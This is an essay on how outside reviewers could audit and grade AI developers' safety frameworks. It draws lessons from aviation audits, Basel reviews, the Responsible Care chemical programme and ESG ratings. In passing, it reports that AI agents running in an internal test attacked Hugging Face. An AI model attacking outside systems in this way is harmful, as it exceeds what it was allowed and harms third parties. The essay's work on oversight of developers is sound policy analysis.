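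The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, added company audits in 2003. Its auditors visit an airline and compare its operations with hundreds of common standards. The airline must correct any failures before IATA lists it, normally for two years, and airlines must pass the audit to be IATA members. For most of the programme's history, airlines chose and paid an accredited audit firm, so the programme has the funding problem too. IATA reports fewer accidents among the airlines it audits, although well-run airlines are also more likely to sign up. The audits do save airlines from repeatedly inspecting each other before they share flights, and AI developers' large customers might value a common audit for a similar reason.

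In 2023 Robert Trager, an international relations scholar, and colleagues applied the aviation model to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models, if their rules and oversight met an international standard. Members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

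Certification gives a country a stronger reason to cooperate than a Basel grade does, because a country that is refused certification could lose trade. Mistakes also do more harm. Reviewers would hesitate to reject a large economy, so a body would probably find it easier to be honest if it started by publishing reviews and added certification later.

### The problem of two host countries

Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. Basel can compare about 20 jurisdictions, each with its own banks, but an AI body would spend most of its effort on two powerful governments. Neither signed the Paris Call, and either could refuse a review or ignore the result. If both stayed out, the body would be reviewing countries where little of the dangerous work happens.

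Aviation is similarly concentrated, since most large airliners come from the United States and Europe. Its record supports both sides of the argument. The US authority scored well in ICAO's audits, but this did not prevent its failure with the Boeing 737 MAX. Other countries relied on its approval of the aircraft, and two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the authority had left much of the checking to Boeing. However, countries that only bought the aircraft turned out to have considerable power. After the second crash, China, the EU and many others grounded it before the United States did, and European regulators examined it themselves before they let it fly again.

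Countries that only use AI have some of the same power. The EU already regulates foreign developers, and a group of countries with large markets could ask for proof that the developer's home authority is competent. This works poorly for models that a company does not release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so no import rule would have covered them. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could restrict such models through the chip supply chain, since they supply essential parts of it, but they would hesitate to do this to the United States because all four depend on it for security.

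Both host countries might also accept a review of their authorities more readily than an inspection of their companies. Reviewers would ask who examined a model and what the authority did next, and the answers would reveal much less than the model itself. In return, each government would learn something about whether the other controls its developers. It is far from certain that they would find this exchange worthwhile, but it requires less of them than any design that puts foreigners inside a laboratory.

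The United States has a more basic gap. No federal authority has a mandate to assess developers' safety frameworks, so an international team would have nothing to review. New York's planned office could fill part of this gap. An American state cannot sign a treaty, but neither the Basel Committee nor the FSB needed one, and state insurance regulators already take part in the International Association of Insurance Supervisors.

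## Publishing the result and what follows a poor grade

A country that gets a poor Basel grade stays on the Committee and will face the next assessment, while a company in a voluntary review can withdraw, sue the assessor or rewrite the promise it broke. The company and the assessor therefore need to agree on the publication rules before the assessment starts, when nobody knows which side the rules will favour.

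### Who approves the report

In Basel the other members approve each report. If AI developers did the same, a few competitors would decide a rival's grade. A board of people with no stake in any developer would be safer. It would check whether the evidence supports each grade and whether other companies got the same grade for the same fault. If it changed a grade, it would have to explain why in the report.

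A company that expects a bad result may stop cooperating before the board meets. The contract can remove much of the benefit of doing so by letting the assessor keep its evidence, finish the parts of the assessment it can, and publish the date the company left. The company could also replace a strict assessor with a lenient one. Anthropic noted that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but that wording lets them choose which ones.

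Lawsuits are another risk. In 1970 *Consumer Reports* published an unflattering review of a Bose loudspeaker. Bose sued the publisher and finally lost in the US Supreme Court in 1984. The courts had treated Bose as a public figure, so it had to prove that the publisher knew its claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A large AI developer would probably face the same test. But a small non-profit might not survive years of litigation, even if it won. It can protect itself by publishing the evidence behind each grade, insuring against legal costs and asking the company to waive claims over honest findings.

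### Time to reply

The timetable in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* suggests how fast a company can respond. Anthropic handed over non-public material on 6 March 2026. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It finished the review on 27 April and published it on 8 May. Anthropic therefore had the draft for 24 days before publication. Countries get three months or more after seeing their provisional grades, but they may need that time to change a regulation. A company that only has to check facts can do it in two or three weeks.

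Even by the end of METR's nine weeks, Anthropic had a model to which the review did not apply, Claude Mythos Preview. The review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

If the company misses the deadline to reply, the assessor should publish anyway and add the reply when it arrives. Otherwise a company could delay a bad grade by not replying. The reply should appear in full beside the report, with a note identifying any new evidence the assessor has not checked.

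### What the company may remove

A company has good reasons to ask for redactions, but it has an interest in the outcome, so someone else should settle disputes over them. A person with full access, whom both sides accepted in advance, could do this within days. The grade itself and a short reason for it should never be redacted.

Readers also need to know how much the conclusions depend on missing text. In the report on its pilot with four developers, METR wrote that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It could not write that about its later study of Anthropic's research speed, and instead published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A review could require every report to include either such a sentence or such a table.

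A company's right to redact a review does not necessarily prevent the assessor from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but still wrote that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

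### Whether a fix counts

Basel gives a country full credit for a rule it corrects before the cut-off date. An AI company could abuse a similar policy by publishing a weak document, waiting for the assessor's list of faults and fixing only those. A company that has already broken its own rules by releasing a model cannot correct the breach.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first answered otherwise, and Anthropic had gone back to them. METR, which reviewed the report, learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR recorded this as a significant issue in its original review, but removed the issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

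Another significant issue remained in the report. The lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "less than 50%", so the risk could be large even if they all chose it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

In an earlier pair of reviews, METR (2026) advised readers to use the review of Anthropic's document as originally received. This is a good default, because the first version shows how well the company does without help. A grader could publish both results, for example "partially non-compliant as found, largely compliant after correction".

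### When to look again

A grade applies only to the version of a framework that the assessor examined, so a new version should carry the label "not assessed" until somebody has checked the changes. METR made a modest promise of this kind in May, when it said it would publish a further review if Anthropic's revised report contained unexpected changes that affected METR's opinion.

Reviewers should also reconsider the affected grades after a serious incident. A company with a poor grade will want an early second review. It can add a missing stopping rule in a day, but nobody can tell whether it will obey the rule until another model reaches a threshold.

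### Promises without grades: Responsible Care

The best evidence on whether outside scrutiny changes companies' conduct comes from research on pollution. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their toxic releases, so researchers can compare what firms promised with what they emitted.

US chemical makers started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Their trade association required members to adopt over 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short. The Seoul commitments have much the same design.

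*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The paper weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant after controls for fixed differences between firms. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership made them look like everyone else.

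The result has limits, because total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have helped by drawing attention to firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. However, estimates that run to 2001 and try to correct for which firms chose to join suggest that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants.

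The association later added outside checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that partly credits the study for the reform. He concludes that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and a credible threat from regulators or campaigners. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 facilities under third-party checks and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. These are the industry's own figures, with no comparison group, so they are weak evidence that the checks worked.

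### Grades without penalties: the KLD ratings

KLD Research & Analytics rated companies for socially minded investors but could not punish them. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) compares firms that KLD first rated when it expanded its coverage with other firms. Firms that received a poor environmental rating tended to cut their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated firms did. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Some of the improvement may be a natural rebound, since King and Lenox also found that dirty firms improved faster, without a grade to react to.

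Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, asked whether a firm also responds when KLD rates its competitors. They studied 252 firms from 2000 to 2004 and compared each firm with itself over time. On average, when the share of rated competitors rose by one percentage point, a firm's emissions were about 6.6% lower. But poorly rated firms responded to rated competitors only in industries with strong competition or heavy regulation, and unrated firms responded only where regulation was heavy.

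The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Taken literally, the estimate means that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a firm's competitors that are rated would halve the firm's emissions. The firms also reported their own emissions.

A good grade can lead a company to do less of what it was praised for. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos's study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s. KLD called a company generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity. Companies that earned the label then cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% to about 1.5%, while those that missed it did not respond. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers worried about looking wasteful to shareholders. An AI developer whose investors want faster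 releases might likewise become less cautious after being praised for unusual caution.

### What carries over to a few AI developers

Sharkey and Bromley measured competition by how concentrated an industry's sales were. Frontier AI probably counts as uncompetitive by that measure, and it is lightly regulated in most places, so their findings would predict little response from a badly graded developer. But a concentrated industry can still be fiercely competitive, and AI developers compete for researchers as well as customers. A poor grade might hurt a company more by driving away safety-minded staff than by driving away a few customers.

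A bigger difference is how much a company must give up to improve. A factory can often reduce emissions by fixing leaks or reusing a solvent, and may save money by doing so. A developer that holds back its best model could lose its lead. Grades will therefore probably do more to get developers to publish missing documents and run tests on time than to stop a release. Similarly, the EU kept the exemptions it valued most after its bad grade in 2014.

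Researchers will also struggle to measure the effect. With five or ten developers, one company's change of leadership could outweigh anything the grades did.

### What a poor grade could cost

Customers can punish a company for a poor grade only if they have a better alternative. The highest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index was only a C+, so buyers could not get both a leading model and a good grade.

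Governments are large customers and can set conditions. US agencies already rely on a common security authorisation for cloud services, FedRAMP, and could ask for a safety review in the same way. In the EU, public buyers must choose criteria that relate to what they are buying, which excludes grades for a company's general policies. A buyer there could more safely use a grade for the tests on one model than an overall grade for its developer.

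Lenders seem to react to ratings. *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?* describes early results from a study by Steffen and two co-authors. When a rating provider changed how it scored companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, most scores fell although the companies had not changed. Loan spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for risk, rose by about 12.5% for the downgraded firms compared with the others. If a developer borrowed $10 billion at a spread of 2 percentage points, a similar rise would add a quarter of a point, or $25 million a year, which is little compared with what a delayed flagship model could cost.

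Shareholders also react, but slowly. When the ratings firm MSCI downgrades a company's ESG rating, funds that invest by such ratings sell its shares over up to two years, and the shares do about 2.4% worse over one year. The company then adjusts its governance but not its environmental or social practices, and does not significantly change its investment.

Insurers could charge badly graded developers more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with badly graded plants. They might start with businesses that use AI, which have smaller and more frequent claims than developers, and ask each business which developer's model it uses. They would still need several years of claims data to find out whether the grades predict losses.

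Loss of signatory status is a weak threat for now, because the Seoul commitments have no membership body that could expel a company. The UN Global Compact, a set of voluntary principles for business, has removed thousands of companies, generally for failing to file progress reports. That reporting requirement is easy to apply, but expelling a company for a poor grade is riskier, because the reviewers would lose access to the company they most need to watch. The reviewers could instead suspend the company's right to advertise its membership.

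### When a broken promise is deceptive

A broken promise can also lead to legal trouble, and the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic shows that the agency is interested. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

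Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, and then skips the test for one model. The claim is specific and, for that model, false. Whether it mattered to customers is harder to establish. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might well have relied on it, while someone using a free chatbot has probably never heard of the developer's safety framework. A promise on a sales page is therefore a bigger legal risk than the same words in an appendix. A vague statement such as "We take safety seriously" carries almost no legal risk, because nobody can show that it is false.

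Penalties often come late. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties when a company violates an order. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted an order to stop. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

A company that openly changes its promise before acting faces much less legal risk than one that breaks it, but it may still have obligations to earlier customers. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of applying a weaker privacy policy to data it had collected under a stronger one. A business that signed a long-term contract because of a developer's stopping rule could make a similar complaint if the developer later dropped the rule. Courts have not yet decided such a case.

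All this gives companies a reason to promise less. In 1998 a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. A company that had said nothing about its factories would not have faced the suit. California's highest court let the case go ahead in 2002, and Nike then decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report. It settled for $1.5 million in 2003.

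Lawmakers can limit this effect by making some promises compulsory, as the EU and California have partly done. They could also reduce penalties for a company that quickly reports its own breach. A common grading standard would also help.

### Signs that the review is failing

Each of the warning signs below can have an innocent explanation, so a reviewer needs a way to tell the difference.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
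|---|---|---|
| Grades only rise | Companies improved | A second team regrades old evidence without seeing the first grades |
| Findings are vague | The details are secret | Two outsiders read each finding and write down what the company would have to change |
| Reports come out late | The company sent new evidence | Compare the delays for good and bad provisional grades |
| Companies leave before a poor result | They merged or ran out of money | Compare the date they left with the date they saw the draft |

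Regrading is the most informative check. Suppose the second team disagrees with the first on ten component grades, and the first team was more lenient on nine of them. If leniency and harshness were equally likely, the first team would be more lenient on nine or more about 1% of the time (11 ÷ 1,024). The real probability is higher, because several grades may concern the same company, but the pattern would still justify an investigation.

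Reviewers can also compare grades with later events. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel did this for KLD's environmental ratings. Firms with more environmental "concerns" went on to have slightly more pollution and more violations, but the "strengths" KLD recorded did not accurately predict either. An AI reviewer could check whether its top grades have the same flaw by listing every serious incident and looking at what it had written about that company beforehand. If "compliant" companies lose control of their models as often as the rest, the criteria are measuring the wrong things.

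Delays are easy to measure if the assessor announces the publication date at the start. The assessor should also count the major models the company releases between the cut-off date and publication.

Departures are harder to interpret because there will be so few. King and Lenox could compare the chemical firms that joined or left Responsible Care with those that stayed, and found little difference. With five AI developers, a single exit could remove the worst grade from the results and raise the average. To make such an exit visible, the reviewers can publish the list of participants on the first day, keep companies that leave in the results, and give the approving board each set of provisional grades before the company sees them.
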